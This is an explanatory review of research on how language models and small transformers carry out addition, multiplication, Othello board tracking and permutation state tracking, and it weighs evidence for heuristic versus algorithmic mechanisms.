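### A partial algorithm with an unreliable carry

Schoolbook addition has two parts, the column sums and the carries. The evidence for digit-wise circuits mostly concerns the column sums. When Baeumel and colleagues swapped groups of neurons, only the intended digit changed in 44 to 54 percent of additions in OLMo 2 7B and 15 to 33.5 percent in Llama 3 70B, so the digits are far from cleanly separated, at least in the larger model. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the units or tens group usually did not transfer a carry.

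"Partial algorithm" is a fair name for this combination. Qwen3-4B reliably computes the column sums when adding three ten-digit numbers, and it could not have memorised the answers to such problems. It estimates the carry with a heuristic that is right in most cases and wrong in a predictable minority.

As with three-digit sums, lack of depth is a poor explanation for the rough carry. A carry-lookahead adder could combine ten columns in about four rounds, and Qwen3-4B has 36 layers. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on multiplication learns an explicit representation of the carry if the answer has a space before each digit. It also suggests that the training data of large pretrained models never required them to carry systematically.

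The arithmetic of carries supports that explanation. When two random numbers are added, looking one digit ahead leaves the carry undecided in 10 percent of cases, looking two digits ahead in 1 percent, and three digits in 0.1 percent. Each extra digit settles a tenth as many cases as the one before, so training does little to favor a longer lookahead, even if a parallel method would need only a few more layers.

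## Multi-digit multiplication: matching fragments of worked calculations

Adding two four-digit numbers takes four column sums, while multiplying them takes 16 products of single digits, followed by aligning, adding and carrying. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) reported in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 got 59 percent of products of two three-digit numbers right and ChatGPT 55 percent, and that accuracy fell to almost zero on larger problems. They argued that such models piece answers together from fragments of calculations in their training data instead of learning to multiply.

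Current models multiply much longer numbers correctly, so those scores are out of date. The fragment-matching hypothesis is harder to settle. Later work has defined it precisely and has also found small networks that do learn to multiply.

### A calculation as a graph

Dziri and colleagues represent a calculation as a computation graph. Each node is a value, and arrows lead to it from the values that produce it. For 7 × 49, the inputs are the digits 7, 4 and 9, and the schoolbook method gives this graph:

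| Layer | Values |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7, 4, 9 |
| 1 | 7 × 9 = 63 and 7 × 4 = 28 |
| 2 | 3 (the last digit of 63) and 6 (the carry) |
| 3 | 28 + 6 = 34 |
| 4 | 4 (the last digit of 34) and 3 (the carry) |
| 5 | 343 |

A node's layer is the length of the longest path to it from an input. The highest layer number is the graph's reasoning depth, which is 5 here. Reasoning width approximates how many values a calculation has to keep available at once, based on the most common distance between a node and its nearest input. A simpler measure, average parallelism, is the number of nodes divided by the depth, which is 11 / 5 = 2.2 here. The models were less accurate on problems with higher average parallelism.

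These numbers apply to the schoolbook method, not to the network. A network that multiplies in some other way might need fewer sequential steps.

Parts of an answer can be easy even if the whole is hard. To find the easy parts, Dziri and colleagues used relative information gain:

RelativeIG(Y, X) = [H(Y) − H(Y | X)] / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty (entropy) about an output digit Y, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the input digits X. The result is 1 if X determines Y and 0 if X says nothing about it. They calculated these values for products of two four-digit numbers:

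| Output digit | Known input digits | Relative information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Last | Last digit of both numbers | 1.00 |
| Last | Last digit of one number | 0.22 |
| Second from last | Last digit of both numbers | 0.10 |
| First | First digit of both numbers | 0.79 |
| Second | First digit of both numbers | 0.09 |

A model can get the first and last digits of a product mostly right from two pairs of digits, without working out the middle. The models got those digits right far more often than the whole answer. They were also good at predicting how many digits the answer has and how many zeros it ends in.

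### What GPT-3 learned from 1.8 million products

To rule out a lack of training as the cause of the errors, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, training the finished model further on multiplication. The data consisted of about 1.8 million problems with answers, covering every size up to three digits by three and four digits by two. They set aside a tenth of the problems for testing. GPT-3 got nearly all of these right, so it had not just memorized individual answers, but its accuracy collapsed on larger problems.

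They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on scratchpads, which are worked solutions that show every digit product and carry before the answer. Again, the model was nearly perfect on the problem sizes in its training data and failed on wider or deeper computation graphs. This is stronger evidence against the idea that GPT-3 had learned a procedure, because a person who can follow the written procedure for three digits can usually follow it for four.

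Small networks sometimes begin to generalize long after they have fitted their training data, so Dziri and colleagues also kept training well past that point. They trained for 420,000 steps on plain answers, for $50,000, and for 30,000 steps on scratchpads, for $40,000. Neither run improved the results on larger problems. Covering every size up to five digits by five would have taken about 9.1 billion examples, which they estimated would cost $12 million even without scratchpads.

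GPT-3's errors might also have come from the way it splits numbers into tokens, so the researchers trained a smaller model, GPT-2 XL, from scratch with one token per digit, on 90 million products of up to four digits by four. It still failed on three-digit test problems. Unlike the problems GPT-3 failed on, these were within the range of the training data, so the failure looks more like not learning a method at all than being unable to extend one.

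### Does success follow from familiar fragments?

The main evidence for the hypothesis comes from Dziri and colleagues' counts of how often fragments appeared in the training data. A fragment is a value in a computation graph together with everything that led to it. In 7 × 49, the fragment for the carry of 6 consists of 7, 9, 63 and 6, and it also occurs in 7 × 19 and 7 × 89. Fragments from correct test answers were significantly more common in the training data than fragments of the same depth from wrong answers. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models reduce reasoning to "linearized subgraph matching", where "linearized" means written out as a sequence of text.

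This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The count uses the graph that the model wrote, including any mistakes. A wrong step such as 7 × 9 = 61 never occurs in correct training examples, so wrong answers would tend to contain rarer fragments even if the model followed general rules and sometimes made errors. A network that infers a general method from examples will also probably be most reliable where it has seen the most examples, just like a network that stores fragments.

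A better test would change how often certain fragments occur in training and measure the effect, or look for the stored fragments inside the network. Dziri and colleagues had no access to the internal activity of GPT-3 or GPT-4, and they acknowledge that their scratchpad analysis can only establish correlations.

Dziri and colleagues also sorted the mistakes in the written steps. A value can be wrong because the model miscalculated it from correct inputs (a local error) or calculated it correctly from wrong inputs (a propagation error). Propagation errors were usually more common. They take this to mean that the models had memorized the single steps but couldn't combine them. However, a propagation error is a step done correctly, and anyone who makes an early mistake in a long calculation will produce many of them.

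When the model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size that was not in the scratchpad training, 82.3 percent of its correct answers followed working that contained at least one error. The model evidently didn't derive those answers from its working alone. Dziri and colleagues suspect that it had memorized the products from its original training data. But there are 810,000 products of this size, so it may also have calculated the answers in a way the working didn't show.

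### Errors that multiply

*Faith and Fate* also gives a mathematical argument for why long calculations should fail. Suppose a calculation has n separate steps, each with probability ε of going wrong, and a wrong step almost never leads to the right answer. The probability of a correct answer is then about (1 − ε)ⁿ, the same formula as for close carries in long additions. With an error rate of 1 percent per step, a 100-step calculation is correct about 37 percent of the time.

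If each step uses the result of the previous one, a later step may accidentally repair an earlier mistake. Let c be the highest probability of such a repair, and let s(n) be the probability that the result is still right after n steps. Then

s(n) ≤ (1 − ε − c) · s(n − 1) + c

As n grows, this bound approaches c / (c + ε). For ε = 1 percent and c = 0.1 percent, long calculations would be right at most 9 percent of the time.

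The first formula assumes that errors are independent. If the 1 percent of steps that are wrong all fell within 1 percent of the problems, the other 99 percent of problems would be solved correctly, whatever their length. Independence was a fair approximation for Gemma 3 27B's carries, but researchers have to check it for each model and task.

The second formula depends heavily on c. Dziri and colleagues assume that c is tiny because they count only accidental repairs. A model that rereads its working and corrects half of its mistakes would have a c of about 50 percent, which would raise the bound to 98 percent.

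Even where the assumptions hold, the argument doesn't support the fragment hypothesis specifically, because the same formulas apply to a person who knows the schoolbook method perfectly but occasionally makes a mistake.

### Pattern matching as swapping fragments

Researchers often call a model's behaviour "pattern matching" only after it has failed. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition meant to predict the failures. Under this definition, a learner can treat two fragments of input as interchangeable if swapping one for the other has never changed the answer.

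Suppose a learner sees that 2 × 6 + 5 and 3 × 4 + 5 both give 17, which is evidence that "2 × 6" and "3 × 4" are interchangeable. If it then sees 2 × 6 + 7 = 19, it can infer that 3 × 4 + 7 = 19 without knowing what × and + mean. Two fragments are functionally k-equivalent in a set of training data if they occur in at least k shared contexts and give the same answer in all of them. The k-coverage of the data is the set of inputs the learner can reach from a training example through a chain of such swaps. Pattern matching, in this sense, is correct generalization within the coverage. Anyone can compute the coverage from the data before training a model.

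To test the definition, Chang and colleagues needed tasks where swapping is the only thing that works. They replaced arithmetic with random tables. In the simplest task, the answer is

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are any of 50 symbols, and f₁ and f₂ are tables filled in at random. Only 70 percent of the entries in each table ever appear in training. They trained a GPT-2 model with eight layers on 10,000 examples.

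On inputs outside the coverage, the model stayed at chance (1 in 50) however long it was trained. On inputs inside the coverage, it did better when more shared contexts supported the necessary swaps. One shared context was not enough in practice. With 5,000 training examples, the coverage at k = 1 already included every test input whose table entries had appeared in training, but the model could not reliably solve all of them even with 10,000. The model's internal vectors also fit this account. Two pairs of symbols that lead to the same intermediate value get similar vectors, and the similarity is greater when the data provide more evidence that the pairs can be swapped.

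Chang and colleagues also proved how much data such a learner needs. For the two-step task with n symbols, the number of examples must grow roughly as n to the power of

2.5 − 0.5 / k

so the exponent is 2.25 for k = 2. In experiments it was 2.26, which means that doubling the number of symbols requires almost five times as much data. A three-step task had an exponent of 2.58. Increasing the size of the model from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters didn't change these exponents, so a larger model was no substitute for more examples.

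Generalization is harder when one symbol affects the answer by two paths, as in a task where x₂ is an input to f₁ and also directly to f₂. Two pairs (x₁, x₂) with the same intermediate value are then interchangeable only if they also share x₂, so the training data contain far less evidence that any two pairs can be swapped. The model failed to generalize fully even when trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible inputs. After 36,000 passes through the data it reached 96 percent accuracy, but it had learned a separate version of each intermediate value for each x₂. Having the model write out the intermediate value before the answer reduced the data needed in general, but only partly solved this problem.

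Multiplication has many such paths. In 12 × 34, the digit 4 determines the last digit of the answer through 2 × 4. It also affects the tens digit through 1 × 4 and any carry from 2 × 4. Multiplication should therefore be very hard for a pure pattern matcher.

Unlike a random table, arithmetic has regularities. The same multiplication facts apply in every column, and 3 × 4 equals 4 × 3. Chang and colleagues list these two regularities, the reuse of one operation and the general properties of an operation, as separate ways to generalize beyond the coverage. Their definition therefore describes what a model could do by swapping fragments alone, but doesn't establish whether GPT-3 did more.

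### Learning to multiply without writing the steps

The clearest evidence against a general inability comes from GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first trained it to write out its working. For 12 × 34, it would write 48 + 360 and then 408, with the digits of every number in reverse order. They then repeatedly removed a few tokens from the beginning of the working and trained the model further, until no working was left. The table compares the results for multiplying two numbers of equal length.

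| Model and method | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, writes out its working | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, trained only on answers | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, working gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4, five examples, no working | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For nine-digit numbers, the original working was typically 246 tokens long. An earlier method trained a model that didn't write out its working to imitate the internal states of one that did. According to *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), this raised the accuracy of GPT-2 Medium on five-digit numbers from 2 to 96 percent.

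Even without written steps, the model writes the answer one digit at a time, starting with the last digit, and uses a separate forward pass for each digit. Each pass can draw on what the network computed at earlier positions. But the digits already written don't contain the carries, so the model has to work those out internally, along with any new digit products. The ninth digit from the right, for example, depends on nine new products as well as a carry.

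The training is fragile. Deng and colleagues removed eight tokens of working in each pass through the data. When they removed 16, the model never learned the task. In one comparison on nine-digit numbers, one run succeeded and another failed, though they differed only in their random starting point. Removing the working from the end instead of the beginning gave much worse results. Deng and colleagues suspect that the last steps are harder to internalize because they depend on earlier ones and leave the network only a few positions in which to compute them. With 11-digit numbers, the model could not internalize all the steps.

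### Inside a two-layer multiplier

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied what the gradual method teaches by applying it to the smallest network in which it worked, which had two layers and four attention heads. It got 100 percent of its four-digit test products right. When trained only on answers, the same network got about 1 percent right, although 81 percent of its individual digits were correct.

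Multiplication needs one running quantity per column. If we number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and write a and b for the two numbers, then

ĉ(k) = (sum of all a(i) · b(j) with i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

The last digit of ĉ(k) goes into the product, and the remaining digits form the next carry. For 12 × 34, ĉ(0) is 2 × 4 = 8, which gives a digit of 8 and no carry. ĉ(1) is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives a digit of 0 and a carry of 1. ĉ(2) is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the product is 408.

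In the successful network, each first-layer head picks out one digit from each number and stores the pair at a position in the text. To produce a digit of the answer, second-layer heads attend to the positions that hold the pairs it depends on. For column 2, for example, they attend to the position of b(0), which holds the pair (a(2), b(0)), and the position of b(2), which holds (a(1), b(1)) and (a(0), b(2)). Using a linear probe on the second layer, Bai and colleagues could read ĉ(k) fairly accurately in the successful network, but much less accurately in the network trained only on answers. The successful network also represents digits using waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, much like the models in the rotation account of addition.

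This organized method is hard to describe as a collection of remembered fragments. It is also highly parallel, because the first layer can collect many pairs of digits at once. However, Bai and colleagues call their account partial and tested only four-digit numbers, so they haven't shown that the network has a method for numbers of any length.

The network trained only on answers learned the first digit and the last two almost immediately, and the third digit from the right later. It never learned the four digits in between. This matches the relative information gains in *Faith and Fate*, where the ends of a product depend mostly on a few input digits. Bai and colleagues describe the result as a local optimum, a state in which small changes to the weights no longer bring the network closer to the solution. A 12-layer network got stuck in the same place.

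Adding a second training target was enough to avoid this. It rewarded the network for being able to predict ĉ(k) from its second-layer attention heads. The two-layer network then reached 99 percent with no written working at any stage. So the network can represent the solution, but ordinary training didn't find it. A preference for fewer serial steps can't explain that failure, because the network that failed and the two that succeeded all have two layers.

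How badly ordinary training fails depends on the setting. Bai and colleagues started from an untrained network and used 80,800 examples, a tenth as many as Deng and colleagues. In Deng and colleagues' earlier work, GPT-2 Small trained on answers alone reached 29 percent accuracy on four-digit numbers, and GPT-2 Medium, which has twice as many layers, reached 76 percent. They also list MathGLM-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, which got 95 percent of four-digit and 90 percent of five-digit products right without working.

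Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes the view that multiplication is hard because distant digits affect one another. Wei lays out the products of all pairs of binary digits on a grid, where each step of the calculation involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule for one step from numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits. Applied repeatedly, the rule gave the right answer for every product tested, with numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits. Transformers given the same grid also learned the single step perfectly, but failed when repeating it.

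The comparison somewhat favors the small network. The grid already contains the digit products, and training supplied the correct result of every step, so the network only had to learn to move, add and carry. It also took 4,106 consecutive steps for the largest numbers. The experiment shows how well a short serial rule can generalize if the network can repeat it as often as necessary, which a standard transformer can't do within one pass.

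### One addition module for numbers and variables

*Faith and Fate* claims that models master single operations but fail to combine them. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, studied a tiny transformer that does combine two. It receives problems such as

c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?

and has to look up b and then add, here giving 36. Sums wrap around at 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. The network has two layers with one attention head each, and only the second layer has an MLP.

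Exoo and colleagues withheld about 30 percent of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers from training. If they withheld 1 + 3, the network never saw it in any form, including c + 3 with c = 1. They also kept certain variables out of the first or the last place in the sum. The network still got 99.4 percent of the withheld pairs right, and 99.6 percent of the problems with variables in new places. Swapping interchangeable fragments can't explain this, because no training example contains a withheld pair. The network must be using the regularity of addition itself.

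In the first layer, each number in an assignment takes in information about the variable in front of it, and the equals sign about the two terms of the sum. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the number whose variable matches the one in the sum. The MLP then receives almost the same input for "b + 9" with b = 7 as for "7 + 9", and adds the numbers using waves. When Exoo and colleagues isolated this part of the network and fed it pairs of numbers directly, it got 99.94 percent of all sums right. The same module therefore does the addition in both cases, much as one group of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B handles plain sums, months and hours.

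The network could add plain numbers within about 5,000 training steps. The ability to look up variables then appeared abruptly, around step 5,300, and connected to the existing addition module. The network kept failing on one variable, b, in a position where it had never appeared in training, until roughly step 15,000. To generalize, the network also had to see at least a quarter of all pairs of numbers.

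This is a much simpler task than long multiplication, and the detailed analysis covers one training run. The result refutes the idea that transformers can only recombine fragments they have seen, but it doesn't show how often large language models learn such modules from ordinary text.

### How current models multiply

Some recent models can solve the problems that GPT-4 failed. In June 2026, current models attempted seven multiplications in the informal test *LLM Mental Math*, ranging from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each scored 35 out of 35, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored 10.

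In May 2025, no model passed the nine-digit problem, but that result is unreliable because the test program had rounded the expected answer and would have marked an exact answer wrong. The other results from the earlier run, in *are llms any good at mental math*, are more informative. On average, the models solved 1,234 × 5,678 in 66 percent of cases and the seven-digit problem in 10 percent. OpenAI's reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, solved every problem except the nine-digit one, using tricks like those people use in mental arithmetic.

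Writing out the steps is probably the main reason for the improvement, since it lets a model spread a long multiplication over many forward passes. Bai and colleagues point out that some commercial models may also use a program to do the calculation. Neither version of the test measured how many digits a current model can multiply without writing out steps, or examined how it produces each step.

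## Tracking a changing state: board games and permutations

A network can compute the digit products of a multiplication in any order, or all at once. A board game seems to allow less freedom, because the effect of a move depends on the position left by the earlier moves. A person reading a list of moves would update the board after each one. A transformer that did this within a single forward pass would need at least one layer per move, so a network with eight layers could track at most eight moves of a 60-move game.

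### A board inside a move predictor

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if the new disc and another disc of the same colour enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc can therefore change colour many times after it is placed.

OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters, trained on 20 million games of random legal moves to predict the next move from the previous ones. It never received a board or the rules, yet over 99 percent of its predicted moves are legal. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the results of probing the network. Linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty were wrong more than 20 percent of the time, but probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about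 to move, were over 99 percent accurate from layer 4 on (counting from layer 0). Editing the internal state along these directions changed the predicted moves, so the network uses this board representation. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board with up to 99 percent accuracy.

### One rule, from the edge to the centre

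The probes show that the network has a board but not how it computes one. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces one rule in detail. Squares have a letter for the row and a number from 0 to 7 for the column, so A4 is on the edge, and B4, C4 and D4 lead from it to the centre. The rule is:

If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".

"Theirs" means the squares belong to the player who just moved. D4 needs no check because it is one of the four squares occupied from the start.

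A single neuron in layer 1 makes this update. It receives a strong signal when the last move is A4, but a neuron in layer 0 switches it off if B4 is empty. If there was an earlier move on B4, three attention heads carry that information and keep the layer-0 neuron inactive. The note doesn't trace how the network checks C4.

The rule takes no account of who owns B4 and C4, or of whether the move captured anything in this column. A player may have chosen A4 to capture discs along the edge or a diagonal. The note's 50 test games include such cases:

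| B4 and C4 after a move on A4 | Games | Neuron active? | Update to B4 and C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "theirs" | 37 | Yes | Right |
| At least one empty | 6 | No | None |
| At least one "mine", none empty | 7 | Yes | Wrong for at least one |

When the neuron is active, its update is correct in 37 of 44 games (84 percent). In the other seven, the network reaches the correct colours later, but always by layer 4.

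The rule also accounted for only 20 to 25 percent of the change in C4 from undecided to "theirs" in the game where the researchers discovered it. Two other neurons in the same layer pushed several squares in that column toward "theirs". The rule doesn't apply to similar lines elsewhere on the board, so the network needs other neurons for those.

Researchers who traced OthelloGPT's computation concluded in 2024 that it probably computes the board with a bag of many such independent rules, though they couldn't rule out that it also uses a compact algorithm. They also saw the model's representation of squares switch back and forth between states across the early layers, as expected if many rules that are usually right were correcting each other.

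### From the board to the legal moves

The rules for legal moves are easier to find. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move on some square legal. The same researchers searched layers 4 to 6 for neurons that are active exactly when a pattern for one particular move is present, and found near-perfect detectors for about three quarters of the patterns. Removing such a neuron usually lowered the probability of its move only slightly.

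Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron, using a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board to predict the neuron's activity. The trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well (R² above 0.7). When the researchers replaced the activity of these neurons with the trees' predictions, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Replacing it with each neuron's average activity made the network's predictions much worse.

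For each square, they then chose two patterns that make a move there legal and switched off the neurons for the first. Outside the central 16 squares, the move's probability fell by at least 90 percent in 34 percent of positions where only the first pattern was present, compared with 8 percent where only the second was. The neurons therefore do what their trees describe, but in most positions something else keeps the move's probability from falling that far. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they are missing other mechanisms.

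The evidence is weaker for the discs that change colour. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* tested neurons that seemed to flip discs along particular lines. For each move, the experiment kept only the neurons whose rule applied and replaced the rest with their average activations. In the early layers, this predicted the flips no better than replacing every neuron. The test covered a narrow set of rules, and its author doesn't rule out a programming error, but the result is a reason not to assume that neurons with readable patterns are enough to compute the flips.

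In the same work's approximate account of attention, the heads copy each square's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the square. This account reproduced the colours after the real attention layers for 82 percent of occupied squares. It also fits one reader's argument, made about the 2024 findings, that the network can't feed its finished board from one move into the calculation for the next, so whatever it copies forward must be only partly worked out. Guesses that are probably right are a natural form for such information.

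### Does the patchwork play consistently?

A network could predict legal moves without tracking the position correctly. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a stricter test, which compares different openings that lead to the same board. The same continuations are legal after each opening, so a network that tracks the board should accept the same ones.

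One Othello network was trained on random games and another on championship games. Both did well at predicting legal next moves and on probes. But the championship network treated most pairs of equivalent openings differently, and it failed immediately when some of its moves were replaced with other legal ones. The network trained on random games passed the equivalent-openings test and played near-perfect games whatever legal moves were substituted.

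Vafa and colleagues found the same difference in networks trained on routes through Manhattan. A network trained on shortest routes gave valid directions 99 percent of the time, but only 8 percent when random detours replaced a tenth of its turns. Another, trained on random walks, still gave valid directions almost every time with those detours. Random data contain many situations that don't occur in sensible play or driving, so training on them exposes and corrects rules that hold only in typical situations.

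OthelloGPT, the network with the 84 percent rule, is the one trained on random games. Its parts are rough, but its play is consistent, though not perfect. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1 percent at move 58, near the end. This may be partly because the network has more moves to account for, but late positions also differ in other ways, such as having few empty squares.

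### Eight moves in three rounds

For simpler systems, there is an exact way to avoid updating the state move by move. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and a rule for the next one:

q(t) = δ(q(t − 1), σ(t))

Here q(t) is the state after t inputs, σ(t) is the latest input, and δ is the update rule. Liu, Ash and colleagues proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) that a transformer can carry out T such updates with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with T.

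The method combines the moves with each other before applying them to any state. This works because composition is associative, which means that the grouping doesn't matter as long as the order stays the same. Suppose three cups stand in a row as ABC. Move L swaps the two on the left, and move R swaps the two on the right. The moves are L, R, L, L, R, L, R, L. One at a time, they give

ABC → BAC → BCA → CBA → BCA → BAC → ABC → ACB → CAB

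The other way is to combine neighbouring moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on:

| Level | Combined effect of each group |
|---|---|
| 1 | Moves 1–2: first cup goes to the end. Moves 3–4: no change. Moves 5–6: last cup goes to the front. Moves 7–8: last cup goes to the front |
| 2 | Moves 1–4: first cup goes to the end. Moves 5–8: first cup goes to the end |
| 3 | Moves 1–8: last cup goes to the front |

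Moving the last cup of ABC to the front gives CAB, as before. Each entry in the table describes what a group of moves would do to any arrangement of the cups, rather than a particular arrangement, so the groups can be worked out at the same time. Eight moves need three levels, and 1,000 moves need ten.

A transformer can compute one level per layer. In the first layer, each position combines its move with the one before it. In the second, it combines its result with the one from two positions back, and in the third, with the one from four positions back. After three layers, every position has the combined effect of the last eight moves, so the network has the state after every move, not just the last. However, in the general construction by Liu and colleagues, the width of the running state grows in proportion to the number of possible states, and the width of the MLPs grows with the square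 of that number.

### When a fixed number of layers is enough

Some automata need fewer steps. If each input either toggles a light or leaves it alone, the order of the inputs doesn't matter. One attention head can compute the share of toggles so far, and an MLP can determine whether their number is odd or even. One layer is enough for a sequence of any length, if the MLP can handle the counts that occur.

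Liu and colleagues extended this to all "solvable" automata, a class that includes the three cups, using a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes. According to the theorem, such an automaton can be broken down into counters that wrap around and memory cells that can be overwritten. A transformer can simulate these parts with a depth that depends on the number of states but not on the input length.

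If five cups can be shuffled in any way, a constant number of layers can't track them over arbitrarily many moves unless two classes of circuits that complexity theorists believe to be different are the same. According to *T^2MLR* (2026), the shallowest solution that transformers are known to learn for five objects combines the moves in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, which takes log₂ N layers (rounded up) for N moves.

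### What training finds, and where it breaks

To see whether training finds such solutions, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata. Each training sequence had 100 random inputs, with the correct state given after every input. For each automaton, including the one for five objects, at least one network got more than 99 percent right on new sequences. The networks trained on at most a million sequences, too few for memorizing whole sequences to explain this result. The more complex automata needed deeper networks. But training was unstable, and the figures are for the best of 20 runs.

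The networks did much worse on unusual inputs. In the toggle task, half of the training inputs were toggles, so a sequence of 100 inputs typically had between 40 and 60 toggles and almost never had 80. When the experimenters changed the share of toggles, accuracy fell, and the errors were concentrated at counts that were rare in training. We would expect this if the network counts the toggles and then looks up whether the count is odd. A network that flips one bit at each toggle would not need to represent the count.

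Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Recurrent networks, which update a stored state after each input, stayed at 100 percent in both tests. Transformers that wrote out the state after each input also stayed at 100 percent once Liu and colleagues had trained them to attend mostly to recent text.

"Shortcut" therefore has two meanings. Liu and colleagues use it for any method, even an exact one, whose depth grows more slowly than the number of updates. In machine learning, the word more often means a misleading pattern that fails outside the training data. A network that has learned the first kind incompletely also has the second kind, because its intermediate values, such as the count, are reliable only in the range covered by its training data.

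### Two mechanisms in language models

Liu and colleagues didn't determine in general which of the possible shortcuts their networks had learned. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) investigated this question in GPT-2 and Pythia models trained to track three or five objects through 100 rearrangements. They first worked out what activation patching would show for different methods. To patch a model, they changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored one layer's original activations from the beginning of the text up to some position. If a model combines rearrangements in a tree of pairs, the distance that information about the first rearrangement travels along the text should double with each layer, whereas in a step-by-step method it should grow by one position per layer.

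The models consistently showed one of two patterns. Some matched the tree. Others first determined the parity of the result, that is, whether an even or odd number of swaps would produce it. Determining parity takes only a few layers and rules out half of the arrangements (60 of 120 for five objects). These models then used something like the tree to choose among the rest.

Linear probes supported this division. In models of the second kind, the probes could read parity from early layers, and some attention heads attended to rearrangements with odd parity. Li and colleagues caution that passing their tests for a method is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses it.

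The models that used parity first generalized less well. Both kinds were nearly perfect up to about the length of their training sequences and then failed abruptly, but in the parity models, accuracy on the full answer collapsed at shorter lengths than accuracy on parity. The order of the training examples alone could determine which method a model learned. Training on parity beforehand pushed models towards the second method. Apparently, the parity heuristic was useful and easy to learn but made the rest of the calculation harder to learn robustly.

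Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step simulation, which these models had too few layers to carry out for most of a 100-step sequence. More surprisingly, they also found no sign of the constant-depth method for three objects, although it would have needed fewer sequential steps than the tree method.

### Longer sequences and current models

These successes depended on giving the models the correct state after every move during training. When Liu and colleagues revealed only a small share of the states for five objects, transformers often failed to find a good solution, but recurrent networks still found one. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) presented permutations as computer code that occasionally prints values, which is closer to ordinary training text. Transformers failed there too, while suitable recurrent networks succeeded.

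*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) separates four kinds of update to variables in a program. The easiest kind sets a value once, the next overwrites it, the third changes it relative to its old value (x = x + 5), and the hardest swaps two variables. Transformers with 275 million parameters, trained on sequences of 8 to 256 updates, learned the first two kinds within that range but became unreliable beyond it. They never fully learned swaps, even at the lengths they were trained on.

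Four recent commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did well on the two easier kinds. On the two harder ones, they fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. These models can reason in writing, so the results don't measure what a single forward pass can do. Writing out each state is an exact method in principle, but models don't always follow it to the end. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), ten models reasoned through documents with 1,000 room swaps. Three solved all five documents, and five solved at most one.

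### Why Othello is harder to fold up

The tree of pairs and the Othello rules are both shallow, parallel alternatives to updating a state move by move. A shallow method can be exact, as the tree is for every sequence that fits its depth, but the A4 rule is wrong in about one in six of its uses.

The number of states may explain much of the difference. Three cups have 6 arrangements and five have 120, so a network has room to represent the effect of a group of moves on all of them. Each of the 64 squares on an Othello board can be black, white or empty, which gives 3⁶⁴ combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁰. Even for only the positions that can occur in a game, the general construction would be far too wide for a network with 25 million parameters. There is also no obvious way to summarize ten Othello moves without knowing the board, because each move's captures depend on the colours along up to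 eight lines. A compact, exact, parallel method for Othello may still exist, but nobody has found one in the network.

### Are networks heuristics throughout?

In 2024, findings like those in Othello led alignment researchers to discuss a broader hypothesis, that everything a neural network does consists of simple local functions, such as logical rules and lookups, whose outputs feed into other such functions. More capable models would then mostly have more of these heuristics and better ways of combining them. If this is right, interpretability researchers should look for heuristics and the connections between them, and would not need to find one true set of internal concepts.

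The hypothesis is hard to test, as its proponent acknowledges. Evidence that a chess network looks ahead doesn't refute it, because the network could be using heuristics to look ahead. The proponent also predicts that people will be able to understand the resulting descriptions, and considers this prediction more testable. But simple parts don't guarantee an understandable description. Every logic gate in a computer is easy to understand, yet a list of all the gates wouldn't explain what the computer is doing.

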